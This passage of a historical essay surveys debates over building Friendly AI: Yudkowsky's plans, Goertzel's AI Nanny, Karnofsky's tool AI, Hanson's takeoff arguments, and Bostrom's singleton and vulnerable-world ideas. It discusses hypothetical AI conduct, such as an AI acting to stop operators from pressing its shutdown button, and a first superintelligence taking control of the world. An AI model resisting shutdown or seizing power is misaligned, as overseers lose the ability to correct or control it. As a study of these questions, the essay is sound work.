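Yudkowsky was not strongly confident that Friendly AI was easier or safer than enhancement, and he wrote that he might change jobs if somebody found a better method. He said he would be pleasantly surprised if enhanced people built a Friendly AI before anyone else could build an AI, but he refused to stop work in the hope that they would. He argued that if AI turns out to be much harder than enhancement, people will have lost nothing by working on Friendly AI in the meantime, but if it turns out to be easier, waiting could be fatal. This argument holds only if research on Friendly AI does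 not also teach people how to build unfriendly AI.

### Why the argument ends in building instead of opposing AI

Yudkowsky did not conclude that people should oppose AI, although someone who accepted all his warnings could, and he himself called it "excellent advice" not to build a hostile AI in the first place. His reason was his view of what opposition could achieve.

Yudkowsky did not find it plausible that humanity would last for thousands or millions of years without any mind rising above the human level. AI also requires no rare material that inspectors could control. Computers are everywhere, and he thought people lacked only the knowledge to build a dangerous machine. Opponents of AI would therefore need a unanimous strategy that stopped everyone permanently. If they stopped only law-abiding people, someone else would build the first superintelligence. Given a first-mover effect,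 that machine would determine the outcome for everyone. A single group could instead make sure that the first superintelligence is Friendly, provided the problem is solvable. He thought it arrogant to call the problem impossible before anyone had seriously tried to solve it.

This reasoning depends heavily on what would happen if the careful group did nothing. Suppose other developers would then cause a catastrophe with probability *d*. If the group starts its own project, the project finishes first and succeeds with probability *s*, finishes first and kills everybody with probability *f*, and otherwise makes no difference. Starting it reduces the risk of catastrophe if *f*/*s* is less than *d*/(1 − *d*). When *d* is 90%, the project is worth starting even if it is eight times as likely to end in catastrophe as in success. When *d* is 10%, it has to be more than nine times as likely to succeed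 as to end in catastrophe.

The argument therefore depends most on the premise that somebody will build a hostile superintelligence if careful people stay out of the field. Yudkowsky supported this premise less fully than his claims about speed or motive. The idea that some mind will surpass human intelligence in the next million years, like Bostrom's technology completion conjecture, implies little about dates, so it does not rule out a long and useful delay. The calculation also assumes that the group's project does not affect anybody else's. If the group's publications or example encouraged other developers, *d* would rise, and the project could do harm even if it were never finished.

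Yudkowsky wanted the research to start long before anybody could build an AI. He argued that engineers could not add Friendliness to a finished machine, and that its foundations would take years to lay. In 2006 he found almost nobody working on them. The 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth workshop, which gave artificial intelligence its name, included self-improving machines among its topics but did not mention safety. He was also uneasy about the methods researchers were perfecting, because nobody could see how a neural network reached its decisions, and programs that evolve by trial and error might behave unexpectedly outside their test conditions. He feared that the field would develop powerful and widely available techniques that could produce an AI but not a Friendly one, forcing researchers who wanted a safe machine to redo decades of work.

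After 2002, Yudkowsky no longer accepted the excuse that a careful project must hurry because its rivals are hurrying. His new rule, to go no further without knowing that it is safe, greatly reduces the chance that the project kills everybody. It also slows the project, a problem that Shane Legg, an AI researcher who later co-founded DeepMind, raised in the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. Legg expected that making an AI Friendly would take longer than building the first powerful one, so a group that insisted on solving safety first would probably lose the race.

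Yudkowsky replied that the two were not separate jobs, because Friendly AI research is AI research that rules out unstable designs. He added that people cannot see what the problem requires until they stop thinking about their rivals and how much time they have. This is a fair defence of the work, but it does not answer Legg's point about time. A group that ignores its rivals may avoid causing a catastrophe, but under a first-mover effect it can prevent one only if it finishes before they do.

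## Early objections to building Friendly AI

Legg was one of several readers who doubted the plan while the Singularity Institute was still pursuing it. Some critics objected to the goal because they thought developers could make AI safe enough without proving it Friendly beforehand, or that people should build something else first. Others objected to letting a small private group carry out the plan, whatever the merits of the goal.

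### The plan from 2010 to 2013

In their 2010 paper, Yudkowsky and colleagues said the institute's main approach was to promote developing Friendly AI. They preferred this to the global restrictions Joy had called for, because they expected AI's benefits and competitive advantage to make a treaty hard to enforce. But they did not compare an imperfect treaty with a Friendly AI project that might fail.

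They mostly proposed research. Computer scientists would extend existing mathematical models of programs that rewrite themselves without losing their goals, and neuroscientists would study whether a computer copy of a person with known motives might be a safer starting point. Yudkowsky described a more direct role for the institute in a talk posted online in 2011, saying that his job was to work out how to build a Friendly AI and then "go and actually build one".

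In 2013, after the institute had become MIRI, Yudkowsky discussed its strategy with three sceptics: Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell; Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher; and Dario Amodei, a scientist who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. In the published transcript (MIRI, 2014), Yudkowsky said that civilisation did not seem to be handling the problem on its own, so the mission was to "just go do it". He did not insist that MIRI itself build the AI, but he expected success only from a project that had been far more concerned with safety from the beginning than any existing one.

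### Goertzel's "Scary Idea"

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel thought the institute was demanding a proof that was unnecessary and probably impossible. The institute had helped fund his open-source AI project, OpenCog, in 2008 and had given him the title of director of research. In an October 2010 essay on the website of IEET, a technology ethics think tank, he described the "Scary Idea", his name for the claim that anyone who builds advanced AI without a provably safe design will very probably end the human race. Some people who believed this had told him they hoped OpenCog would fail so that it would not kill everybody.

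Goertzel agreed that AI could destroy humanity in the worst case. His complaint was that he had found no clear argument that this was likely, so he assembled one from four claims:

- A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to people.
- Human values are fragile, so an AI with roughly human values would soon lose its respect for them.
- Once an AI reaches a certain level, it is fairly likely to improve itself in a sudden jump that people cannot stop.
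- Such a jump will very probably end badly unless it starts from a provably Friendly design.

He found the first claim reasonably plausible and was much less persuaded by the others. Human values had changed throughout history, which he took as a sign that they were robust. He expected fairly gradual progress until a machine had obviously matched a highly intelligent person, and thought a sudden jump was possible only after that.

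Readers answered Goertzel in *Ben Goertzel* (2010), a discussion on LessWrong, the forum where Yudkowsky published much of his work. One comment pointed out that the main difficulty with fragile values is getting them into the machine correctly, and that most AI programmers underestimate how complicated they are. This weakens Goertzel's evidence from history. Values may have survived so much change because each generation of people inherited a human brain, which a program would not inherit.

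Goertzel had also wondered whether great intelligence might bring a sense of connection with other minds. A participant in the LessWrong discussion argued similarly that a very intelligent machine would see more long-term gain in cooperating with people than in destroying them. Another appealed to comparative advantage, the economic principle that someone who is better at everything can still gain by trading with a less efficient partner. The critics replied that the principle assumes nobody can take the partner apart and build a better one from the pieces. This is a good answer if the machine has that power, but it leaves open how soon a machine would have it, which was Goertzel's main doubt.

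He also had doubts about proving an AI safe. A mathematical proof applies to a real computer only under assumptions about physics, which physicists sometimes revise. Nobody could define "safe" or "Friendly" precisely enough to prove that a system was either. He suspected, too, that any highly intelligent system with realistic computing power would be partly unpredictable. He had sketched a design that he thought might be provably safe, but it would have needed far too much computing power to build.

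Goertzel wanted researchers to build simple systems first, such as "artificial toddlers", robot servants and video-game characters, and study their ethics by experiment. People could then decide together whether to continue, pause or build an "AGI Nanny", an artificial general intelligence (AI that can handle the full range of intellectual tasks) that would watch over the human race. This plan is sensible if AI develops gradually enough for people to learn something about later systems from the early ones. Yudkowsky, however, feared that the important failures would appear only after a machine had become too powerful to correct.

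Despite this disagreement, Goertzel shared the institute's hope that advanced AI could rescue humanity. He suspected that unaided human minds could not manage the technologies they were creating, and that advanced AI offered the best hope of surviving the century. He also agreed that nobody would voluntarily halt technological progress. He therefore wanted to keep building openly and carefully while the theory was still unfinished.

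### Whether developers could add safety later

Steinhardt and Amodei asked in 2013 whether safety had to be part of an AI's design from the start. Steinhardt thought that the more technical safety research people did, the later in development they could add the results. Building safety in from the beginning would take less research, but safety advocates would have to persuade many more developers to cooperate. Amodei imagined Google building a vision system as good as the human visual cortex, using a neural network whose workings nobody could follow, and asked whether an AI that contained it would already be unsafe.

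Yudkowsky said a Friendly design would have places for opaque parts, but he did not know how to add Friendliness to a finished machine made of them. He was content to use a learned system that only formed beliefs about the world. He was more nervous about one that chose actions, and most nervous about one that chose changes to the AI's own code, because a mistake there could permanently alter the AI's purpose.

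They also disagreed about testing. Yudkowsky accepted statistical evidence when the conditions stay the same. If someone draws 1,000 good items from a well-mixed barrel, a standard estimate puts the chance that the next one is bad at about one in 1,000. But a superintelligence would have options that its weaker version lacked, so testing the weaker version would be like sampling from a different barrel.

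Steinhardt replied that the world changes constantly, and that an AI too brittle to cope would fail long before it became dangerous. Amodei suggested that an AI that worked at all might therefore tend to be safe. Yudkowsky answered by distinguishing beliefs from values. An AI that believes things fall upward will make wrong predictions and can discover its mistake, but nothing it observes will contradict a bad goal. His argument explains how an extremely capable machine could still pursue the wrong goal, though it does not show that developers would fail to notice.

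He used a shutdown button to illustrate the difficulty. An AI that wants to build the tallest possible stack of red blocks will build a shorter one if somebody switches it off. Steinhardt proposed having it build as high as it could while always obeying a shutdown signal. Yudkowsky pointed out that such an AI would still have a reason to stop anyone from pressing the button, and Steinhardt agreed.

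Steinhardt argued, more practically, that companies would want AI to pursue goals too complicated to write down, so they would have to work on teaching it those goals. Researchers were already inferring drivers' preferences from how they drove. Yudkowsky objected that the programmers had supplied the relevant categories, such as slippery and smooth roads, and predicted that even in thirty years nobody would be working on the general problem. Steinhardt was closer to right about the incentive. Within a decade, AI companies were routinely training their models on people's judgements of the models' answers, although this does not guarantee that a model has learned the right goal.

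### Karnofsky's alternative of tool AI

The year before the meeting, Karnofsky (2012) had published his own critique, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, which assessed the institute as a possible recipient of donations. One of his objections, which a reader reposted separately as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was that the institute seemed to neglect the difference between a tool and an agent. Google Maps plans routes better than a person can, but it has no goal to achieve in the world. It displays a route, and the driver decides whether to follow it. Karnofsky thought a far more capable AI might work the same way, by printing out a plan and its likely results for people to judge.

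Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, thought the objection was mistaken but conceded that the institute had not yet written a clear answer. In the 2013 conversation, Yudkowsky said an AI that answered questions without having goals might be possible, but would take "an additional 50 years" beyond the time needed for Friendly AI. He expected people to build advanced AI with the help of earlier versions of it, and did not see how a system without goals could help design anything. Without that help, he thought, programmers would have to understand and build the whole mind themselves.

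A planning tool worried Yudkowsky more, because it would already be searching for ways to achieve results. In his example, people ask one for a protein factory that can cure malaria, and the plan might contain a second, smaller AI labeled "malaria curing efficiency modulator". The explanation would be too long to follow, and people who wanted to cure malaria would go ahead. Amodei replied that they could ask the tool to predict the future with and without that component. Yudkowsky accepted that this might catch some errors, and said that if Friendly AI turned out much easier than he expected, one likely reason would be that AI had proved easier to inspect.

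Karnofsky thought Friendly AI was so hard that the chance of achieving it without such a tool was "basically zero". He believed people would do better to wait until they had an AI they could experiment on than to try to solve everything by pure theory. His proposal has a gap, however, because anyone with a good planning tool can turn it into an agent by letting it carry out its own plans, as developers later did with language models. These models also support Karnofsky to some extent, because they could answer questions in ordinary English long before Yudkowsky's fifty years had passed, and researchers can study them directly.

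### Making people smarter before building AI

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who had followed the institute since its early years, wanted to postpone AI. As early as 2004 he suggested that the institute might do more good by publicising the dangers of unsafe AI and planning for intelligence amplification. Around 2011 he proposed investing in cloning or embryo selection to produce many more geniuses, and trying to delay all significant AI projects until those geniuses were old enough to work on Friendly AI. Justin Shovelain had independently circulated a document arguing for "IA first", meaning intelligence amplification before AI. He told Dai that most of the two dozen people he had shown it to agreed, or nearly did.

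Dai's version relied on biology instead of brain copying, so Yudkowsky's main objection was the time it would take. A child conceived in 2011 would be a 25-year-old researcher in about 2037, so the plan needed a delay of decades, which Yudkowsky had doubted anybody could arrange.

In 2025, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes also objected that today's geniuses mostly do not work on Friendly AI and have probably done more to advance unfriendly AI. A world with more of them might make faster progress on everything and reach the same disaster sooner. He saw little connection between intelligence and good judgement about the risks of AI. Dai's proposal could survive this objection if the delay held, because the new geniuses would then have fewer chances to build a dangerous machine. But much of the benefit would then come from the delay, which people could use for safety research even if nobody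 became any smarter.

Dai also warned that research on Friendly AI could help people build unfriendly AI. One defender of the research accepted that it might raise the danger over any given number of years, but thought the problem was more likely to go unsolved forever without it. He recalled estimating the chance of that at about 97% without early research and 95% with it. On these guesses, early research lowers the chance of failure by only two percentage points, so a modest increase in the danger could cancel the benefit.

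MIRI shared Dai's concern. Muehlhauser said in 2013 that somebody would use knowledge about Friendly AI to build AGI, which was an argument for keeping parts of the work secret. Yudkowsky estimated that choosing the machine's goals was only 10% of the job, and that the other 90% was building the rest of the AI to an unusually rigorous standard. Other developers might find much of that work useful.

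### Who should decide, and who could do the work

Hibbard, whose proposal had given Yudkowsky the example of the smiling faces, did not think researchers should be left to choose an AI's values. Hibbard (2003) noted in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* that the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI) had predicted that any rules Congress adopted would be "completely unworkable". The institute had also argued that the most advanced projects would attract the brightest researchers, who would be most likely to handle safety well.

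Hibbard replied that corporations or governments, rather than researchers, would choose the values of the most powerful AI, because it would run on a $5 billion computer that they owned, not on a researcher's $5,000 machine. He expected corporations to choose profit and governments to choose political and military power. Either could hire the researchers or buy their ideas, and a government could seize the work, as had happened with cryptography research in the 1970s. Hibbard thought only a strong public movement could force corporations and governments to protect everybody, through laws and an agency that monitored AI development.

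Hibbard also complained that the institute's guidelines left terms such as "good" and "mistaken" for the programmers or the AI to interpret. A wealthy company could claim to follow the guidelines while defining these terms however it liked. One defender answered that the guidelines concerned minds that would derive their own values. Hibbard replied that values can be derived only from other values, so somebody would still have to choose the first ones.

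Hibbard was right that large organisations would own the most powerful systems. The institute's 2010 argument against a treaty does not address his proposal, because he asked governments to regulate AI projects, not to prohibit them. But engineers cannot obey a law that requires an AI to serve everybody if they don't know how to build one that does. Goertzel suggested that the dispute depended largely on how fast AI would develop.

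Karnofsky questioned whether the institute had the right structure and staff to do the work, and rejected the argument that even a small chance of its being right was enough reason to support it. He still took the problem seriously, and wrote on the GiveWell blog that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides". Muehlhauser largely accepted the criticism of the institute's past competence. In a comment on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he said the institute was undergoing comprehensive changes.

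By 2013 Karnofsky's main concern was that Friendly AI was too hard for a team Yudkowsky had trained himself, and needed a large, decentralised academic field comparable to string theory. Yudkowsky answered that he could not picture a world in which everybody knew how to build a Friendly AI but nobody had learned five years earlier how to build an ordinary one. Karnofsky replied that people had sometimes agreed to hold back a dangerous technology, often with governments taking control of it. Yudkowsky doubted that politicians could understand the danger. He thought they could grasp the risks of biotechnology but not nanotechnology, and that the risks of AI were even harder to understand.

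Yudkowsky also doubted that academics would do the work well. In his experience, people who proposed a way to make AI safe did not try to break their own proposal the way computer security experts routinely do. Karnofsky thought academics would become more critical once they took the problem seriously. Amodei noticed that all of Yudkowsky's examples came from Friendly AI, a subject hardly anyone had studied full-time, so they were weak evidence that academics lacked a skill he had. The criticism was fair, and Yudkowsky's only example from another field was the training of security experts.

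### The argument over the plan in 2025

Dai (2025) returned to the dispute in a late 2025 LessWrong post, *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, arguing that the plan had been bad given what people knew at the time. MIRI had since abandoned it, mainly because alignment, the problem of giving an AI the goals its designers intend, had proved so difficult. Dai thought there had been good reasons to reject the plan even if alignment had turned out to be easy.

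Readers first disagreed about what the plan had been. Dai originally described it as building an AI "to take over the world", but changed this to "world-altering" after a discussion with Oliver Habryka. Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought MIRI had mainly tried to make technical progress and develop a public research field. As evidence for his own account, Dai cited a statement from the period that Yudkowsky usually talked about the Friendly AI being created by MIRI "in particular", or by a functional equivalent. Yudkowsky's 2011 talk supports Dai's account, whereas the research programme in the 2010 paper is closer to Habryka's.

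Dai gave five reasons for thinking the plan was bad. MIRI was relying on its own new and controversial theory of ethics. A small team could not be confident that it had found every hidden flaw in its design, so it would either never switch the machine on or be reckless in doing so. At some point, a few people would gain the power to alter or destroy the world. Most of the world would refuse to trust them with that power. Finally, he argued, the plan encouraged others to join the race.

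He compared the second problem to cryptography. Experts had published mathematical proofs that certain widely used security systems were safe, and the whole field could check them, but years later someone found that one proof rested on a false assumption. A small team working quickly and in secret on a harder problem would be less likely to catch such a mistake. Carl Shulman, a researcher who had worked with the institute, had offered a partial answer many years earlier. He thought one purpose of a small team was that it could abandon a design it could not show to be safe, although, like Yudkowsky's own rule after 2002, this would not stop anyone else.

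Byrnes replied that Dai could not refute the plan by listing its faults because, as he understood it, its supporters had always considered it a very bad plan but better than every alternative. He expected somebody to build a superintelligence eventually, because he thought it would require new ideas more than enormous computing power. He thought an international project modelled on the physics laboratory CERN might follow fairer procedures, but would probably also use untested ethics, miss hidden flaws and put a few people in a position to seize power. It would endanger people who had never agreed to the risk, and if it waited for worldwide consent, somebody else would finish first.

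Byrnes is right that Dai needed to compare the plan with an alternative. Dai agreed that the post should have included his own, which was intelligence amplification combined with a long delay in AI. By the earlier calculation, a team that was as likely to kill everybody as to succeed would reduce the overall risk only if other developers were more than 50% likely to cause a catastrophe if the team did nothing. Byrnes thought that probability was well above 50%, while Dai believed people could still lower it by slowing AI down.

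## The idea of a single benevolent authority

Dai objected that MIRI's plan would give a few people the power to alter the world. Those who hoped AI would rescue humanity from other risks thought somebody or something needed that power, because they saw no other way to stop every dangerous project. Bostrom had warned that one escaped replicator could be fatal. In that case, a defence that relies on many independent governments fails if any one of them does.

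Suppose fifty governments have assemblers, and each has a one in a thousand chance each year of letting out a deadly replicator. The chance that at least one does so within fifty years is about 92%. If a single authority held all the assemblers and was just as careless as each government, the chance would be about 5%. The authority could therefore reduce the risk without being wiser than a government, but it would have to keep assemblers away from everybody else.

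### Bostrom's singleton

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence or supremacy, and can control the main features of its domain, including taxes and the division of territory. The United Nations does not qualify because its strongest members can defy it. Even a world government would not qualify if independent space colonies were within reach of Earth.

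An arms race shows why such an agency might help. Two countries may both prefer a world without nanotechnological weapons, yet each builds them because it cannot be sure the other will not. An agency above them could inspect both and stop whichever cheated, so neither would need to build the weapons. It could enforce a ban on a dangerous technology in the same way, without first persuading every country to agree.

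A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful AI. Bostrom did not think a singleton had to be rigid or intrusive. A superintelligence might enforce a few background conditions, such as security, and otherwise leave people to pursue their own goals without noticing its presence.

He also thought a shared moral code could serve the same purpose without a central government. The code would require its followers to favour other followers. Once enough people had adopted it and could tell who was complying, everyone else would have a selfish reason to join.

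Commenters on Yudkowsky's 2008 post *Singletons Rule OK* discussed whether shared norms could replace a central authority. One suggested that if somebody built a private solar system to torture captives in, a hundred concerned neighbours could threaten him with enormous lasers until he stopped. Another replied that punishing him would use up resources, so neighbours who didn't help would have more left for multiplying, and over a long enough time the willing enforcers might die out. The first commenter answered that enforcers could seize some of the offender's property, and that there might be too few generations for much evolution. Shared norms can therefore replace a central authority only where enforcers recover the resources they use or people stay willing to enforce the norms at a loss.

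Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton. Human societies had grown from bands to chiefdoms, city-states and nations, and he expected the trend to continue. The break-up of empires since 1945 is a large exception. He also expected better surveillance and lie detection to make a singleton easier to create, although cryptography might make central control harder. One route to a singleton would be a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology that let a single group stop everyone else from catching up. If Yudkowsky was right about a first-mover effect, the first superintelligence could form a singleton this way even if nobody had planned one, and its goals would then matter greatly.

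### What the machine would want

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed giving the first superintelligence a goal that would not make its programmers the rulers of the world. He began with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would follow his instruction without helping him. Yudkowsky used "volition" to mean what Fred would choose if he knew better.

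The AI would predict what everybody alive would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were and had developed further in one another's company. It would then act where these predicted wishes agreed strongly enough. Stopping something would take less agreement than making something happen. If the predictions became too chaotic, the young AI would call a programmer or shut itself down instead of guessing.

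Yudkowsky thought programmers were "ordinary shmucks" who deserved no more votes than anyone else. To test the idea, he imagined a team from al-Qaeda that had the skill to build a Friendly AI and sincerely feared getting its values wrong. Neither side could usefully advise the other to adopt its values, but each could advise the other to consult a wiser version of all humanity, so he concluded that he should follow that advice himself. He hoped the proposal would also give people less reason to fight over who built the AI. This works only among teams that already doubt their own judgement, and he admitted he did not know whether even two such teams would agree.

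Yudkowsky meant the proposal as a starting point. The AI would first try to determine what humanity wanted in place of the original program, which might be a constitution, another kind of AI or nothing. He therefore refused to write in a bill of rights. He expected that if he listed ten rights, he would get at least three wrong.

One reader was uncomfortable that a majority could overrule rights he considered absolute. Yudkowsky conceded that if 80% of humanity turned out to be selfish even after this imagined growth, they might vote to exclude the other 20%. He considered having the AI follow each person's volition separately, but thought this would make permanent the programmers' own rules about who counted as a person and how people could affect one another. A collective decision could later give way to individual ones, but not the reverse.

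His main safeguard was a possible "Last Judge", a tolerant person who would look at the predicted outcome and could only approve or reject it. The programmers could switch the AI off before the final launch but could not steer it. If they rejected the first result, they might try a different method, but he thought that making more than about three attempts would amount to choosing the answer they liked.

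These limits would greatly reduce the builders' power without removing it. The builders would still decide whose minds the AI consulted and what it meant to "know more" or to have grown up together, and Yudkowsky acknowledged that these choices could have a huge effect. He had no technical method for carrying out the idea, and he warned that he might abandon it in 2005. He charged members of his mailing list $10 for 48 hours of speculation about what the AI would decide, because he thought such arguments distracted people from the harder problem of building it.

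### Goertzel's AI Nanny

Goertzel thought nobody had any idea how to build what Yudkowsky described. *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011) developed his earlier suggestion of a limited guardian that would hold back dangerous technologies while people learned to create something better.

The Nanny would be somewhat more intelligent than people and would have access to worldwide surveillance systems and a large force of robots. It would prevent the development of any technology that threatened its work. Goertzel was particularly worried about AI, nanotechnology and synthetic biology. It would also help to end disease, involuntary death and shortages of basic goods. Its programming would strongly discourage it from changing its goals, rapidly increasing its intelligence, or doing anything that a large majority of people would oppose if they knew about it beforehand. Within 200 years,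 a figure Goertzel chose arbitrarily, it would hand over control to a more intelligent AI.

His argument has five premises: (1) nobody can practicably halt technological progress; (2) progress lets people do more damage with less skill and money; (3) people will become less and less able to watch for such dangers themselves; (4) a Nanny is much easier to build than a superintelligence that reliably brings about a good future; and (5) a permanent or very long ban on new technology would be undesirable. The last premise, a value judgement, explains the time limit. A year later, however, Goertzel (2012), in *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also considered a Nanny that would hold back superintelligence forever.

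Muehlhauser and Salamon disputed the fourth premise. According to the LessWrong article *Nanny AI*, they thought a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of Friendly AI. Goertzel had already answered a stronger version of this objection. He thought the hardest part of Friendly AI was keeping a machine's goals stable while it rewrote itself into something vastly more intelligent, and the Nanny would not rewrite itself in this way.

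Goertzel's answer removes one large problem, but his AI Nanny would still have to predict what an informed majority would oppose, which is a smaller version of the task Yudkowsky set his AI. The Nanny's limited intelligence would not make it easy to control, either. Goertzel suggested it might be as far above people in intelligence as people are above apes, and apes would have little hope of correcting a human guardian who had misunderstood them.

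He admitted that nobody could specify the Nanny's goals precisely, so he wanted it to listen when thoughtful people told it that it was misinterpreting those goals. But it might misinterpret that instruction too. He replied only "Oops" to the objection that people might discover a fatal flaw just after switching it on. He found the idea odious, as he did government, and asked critics for a realistic alternative that was less odious.

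### The debate with Hanson

The economist Robin Hanson doubted that any single project could get far enough ahead to impose its AI on the world. In *Dreams of Autarky* and the blog posts that followed it in late 2008, he and Yudkowsky debated how quickly one AI could outgrow everyone else. Yudkowsky expected an AI to go from unimpressive to far beyond human ability in weeks or even hours, while its rivals improved more slowly.

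Hanson accepted that if this happened, and nobody could prevent other people from trying, the only reasonable strategy would be to build a Friendly AI first. He found the speed hardest to believe. An AI whose abilities doubled in an hour would be growing far faster than past trends suggested, and the whole change would take less time than the usual gap between competing teams. If the leading team is six months ahead and the change takes ten years, its rivals can stay close behind, but if the change takes a week, the leading team finishes before its rivals begin.

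In a 2010 post, Hanson compared minds to cities. The land around New York is worth trillions of dollars because of how the city is organised, and nobody fully understands why it works so well. Someone with a perfect theory of cities could design a better one, sell the land and use the profits to conquer the world. Nobody worries about this, because cities work well by getting many details right, and planners never know enough to redesign them all at once. Hanson thought minds improve gradually for the same reason.

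Yudkowsky had argued for sudden growth in December 2008 on the grounds that an AI could work on the process that produces its own improvements. He compared this to an investor who reinvests the interest from bonds in more bonds, and so earns interest on the interest. The comparison shows how growth could accelerate, but not how fast it would be, since an investment earning 3% a year takes more than twenty years to double.

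Hanson's other objection did not depend on his being right about the speed. He warned against treating a new technology as a "total tech war", in which each side believes the other wants complete victory and so refuses to share or trade. Such a war can begin just because people expect it. Carl Shulman had suggested that a country with a lead in obedient digital workers could disarm the world's dictatorships. Hanson feared that such talk could persuade other countries to prepare for a fight.

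Yudkowsky answered that the technology itself would determine whether one group could take everything. He described three possibilities:

- Progress is smooth enough that nobody can dominate, even if the competitors share nothing.
- Progress is steeper, so one competitor will dominate if they keep their discoveries secret, but nobody will if they share them.
- Progress includes sudden cliffs, so whoever makes the next discovery may be able to take over even if everyone has shared until then.

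Expectations could bring about a winner only in the second case. He thought nanotechnology probably belonged there and AI in the third.

Hanson used an example to show that expectations would still matter. A person who showed that he meant to squash an ant could get badly hurt if he greatly underestimated the ant's ability to fight back. Likewise, a project that says its AI will take over the world could provoke serious conflict even if the AI could never do it. In his chapter of the same year, Yudkowsky had argued that planning for a sudden jump does little harm if the jump never comes. Hanson's example shows that the plan could do considerable harm if rivals hear about it and believe it. Hanson did say he might join Yudkowsky's coalition if he came to share Yudkowsky's assumptions.

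### Whether people would accept it

In *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), Yudkowsky wrote that programmers should not give an AI their own political or moral views. He pictured a good superintelligence setting up better rules for the world, fading into the background and disappearing when people no longer needed it. But he would not program even this preference into the AI, because it was only his own.

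Hanson replied in the comments that wanting an AI to follow a fair process was still a personal preference. He said many people would not be grateful for such an AI and would see the attempt to put it in charge as "an act of war against them". Yudkowsky compared himself to someone who divides a pie into equal shares. He argued that this person may have a personal preference for fairness, but is not doing the same thing as someone who takes the whole pie.

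The comparison supports the claim that the result would be fair, but people would have to accept that result before seeing it. They could not easily check whether the builders had programmed the AI to consult everyone or had secretly given themselves the final say. Goertzel first suggested that the builders might avoid a secret override because others could capture and torture them for the password. More helpfully, he recommended an open, international and democratic project. He thought the Nanny would require either such cooperation between powerful governments or one group acting without permission.

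Openness would help build trust but could give opponents time to act. Hanson pointed out that if an AI took two years to become powerful and people noticed it after one, the world might have a year to destroy it. Defenders of the plan thought a project could stay secret that long. A commenter then asked what the team would do if a member threatened to go public unless the others changed the AI's values. Secrecy would also prevent the people the AI was meant to serve from consenting to it.

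### Mistakes nobody could undo

A singleton powerful enough to stop every dangerous project could also stop attempts to replace it. Bostrom thought a singleton might last forever if surveillance and other security technologies let it suppress every internal challenge. In 2002 he had listed a repressive world regime as an existential risk.

He also described what the world would lose if independent countries disappeared. If one state adopts a ruinous economic system, its people can emigrate, its rivals may overtake it, and more successful countries give reformers a model. A bad singleton would face none of these corrections. A good one could preserve some of them by allowing different societies to develop within it, but only for as long as it chose to.

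One commenter on *Singletons Rule OK* preferred competing powers and many casualties to any singleton he could imagine. He expected a tyrant to eventually seize control of even a democratic one, leaving people little hope of ever regaining their freedom. Yudkowsky replied that power corrupts people because of human psychology, and that a designer could leave that tendency out of an AI. Goertzel made the same point about the Nanny. But a machine that never becomes corrupt can still have the wrong goals from the start, and it would pursue them more reliably than a dictator would. Yudkowsky agreed that trusting the people who set up the machine was a harder problem.

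Another commenter thought moral uncertainty was a reason to favour a singleton. If people later changed their minds about what mattered, a singleton could dissolve itself, whereas nobody could call back self-copying colonists spreading through space. This is a good reply to the assumption that having many powers keeps every option open, but it depends on the singleton still being willing to dissolve itself when people discover the mistake.

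### Bostrom's later case without superintelligence

In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), Bostrom argued that people might need a worldwide preventive authority even if nobody built a superintelligence. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls drawn so far have been beneficial or mixed, but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. In his main example, physicists discover that anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Some people would want to use it, and ordinary police could not stop them all.

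Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. He described the current world as having limited policing, no effective global government and people with a very wide range of motives. Better policing could stop an individual from using a bomb that is easy to make, and global governance could stop countries from attacking each other when each might gain by striking first.

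To show what sufficient policing might involve, he imagined everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones. Software would flag suspicious behaviour, and human officers would review it and send help if necessary. This would need much less capable machines than Yudkowsky's AI or Goertzel's Nanny, so nobody would first have to work out how to make a superintelligence Friendly. But it would leave people in charge, with the temptations that Yudkowsky hoped to avoid by using a machine.

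Bostrom thought the hypothesis gave people a reason to want stronger policing and global governance, though he did not claim that it was true or recommend building this system at once. He thought people would have to weigh that reason against the danger of tyranny. This is especially difficult because humanity might recover from devastation as he defined it, but might never recover from a permanent tyranny. He set the threshold for devastation well below extinction, at the death of 15% of the world's population or a comparably severe and lasting economic collapse.

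## From general rescue to the pivotal act

In 2004 Yudkowsky wanted the first superintelligence to work out what humanity would want if people were wiser, and then help bring it about. By 2017 he and his colleagues at MIRI had a much narrower job in mind for the first powerful AI. It would carry out one large task for its operators, preventing anyone else from building a hostile superintelligence, and then stop. People could deal with disease, poverty and the long-term future afterwards.

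### An AI that finishes its task

Bostrom called an AI that pursues long-term goals on its own a Sovereign, and one that carries out orders a genie. Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal would have produced a Sovereign. *Task AGI*, an article from Arbital, a website where Yudkowsky presented many of his ideas about alignment, explains why a genie might be easier to build safely. A Task AGI follows a series of human orders, each of which it can complete with limited effort and resources. An AI told to make as many paperclips as possible always has a reason to make another, but one told to make a hundred can finish, as long as its designers also keep it from using ever more resources to check its count.

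If a Task AGI notices that an order is ambiguous, it can ask its operators what they mean. Its designers can try to give it only as much intelligence as the task requires, whereas a Sovereign would presumably improve itself as much as it could. They would also have less to explain, since telling a machine how to cure cancer without killing the patients is difficult but probably easier than giving it a complete account of what is good. The article describes the overall improvement as a step from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

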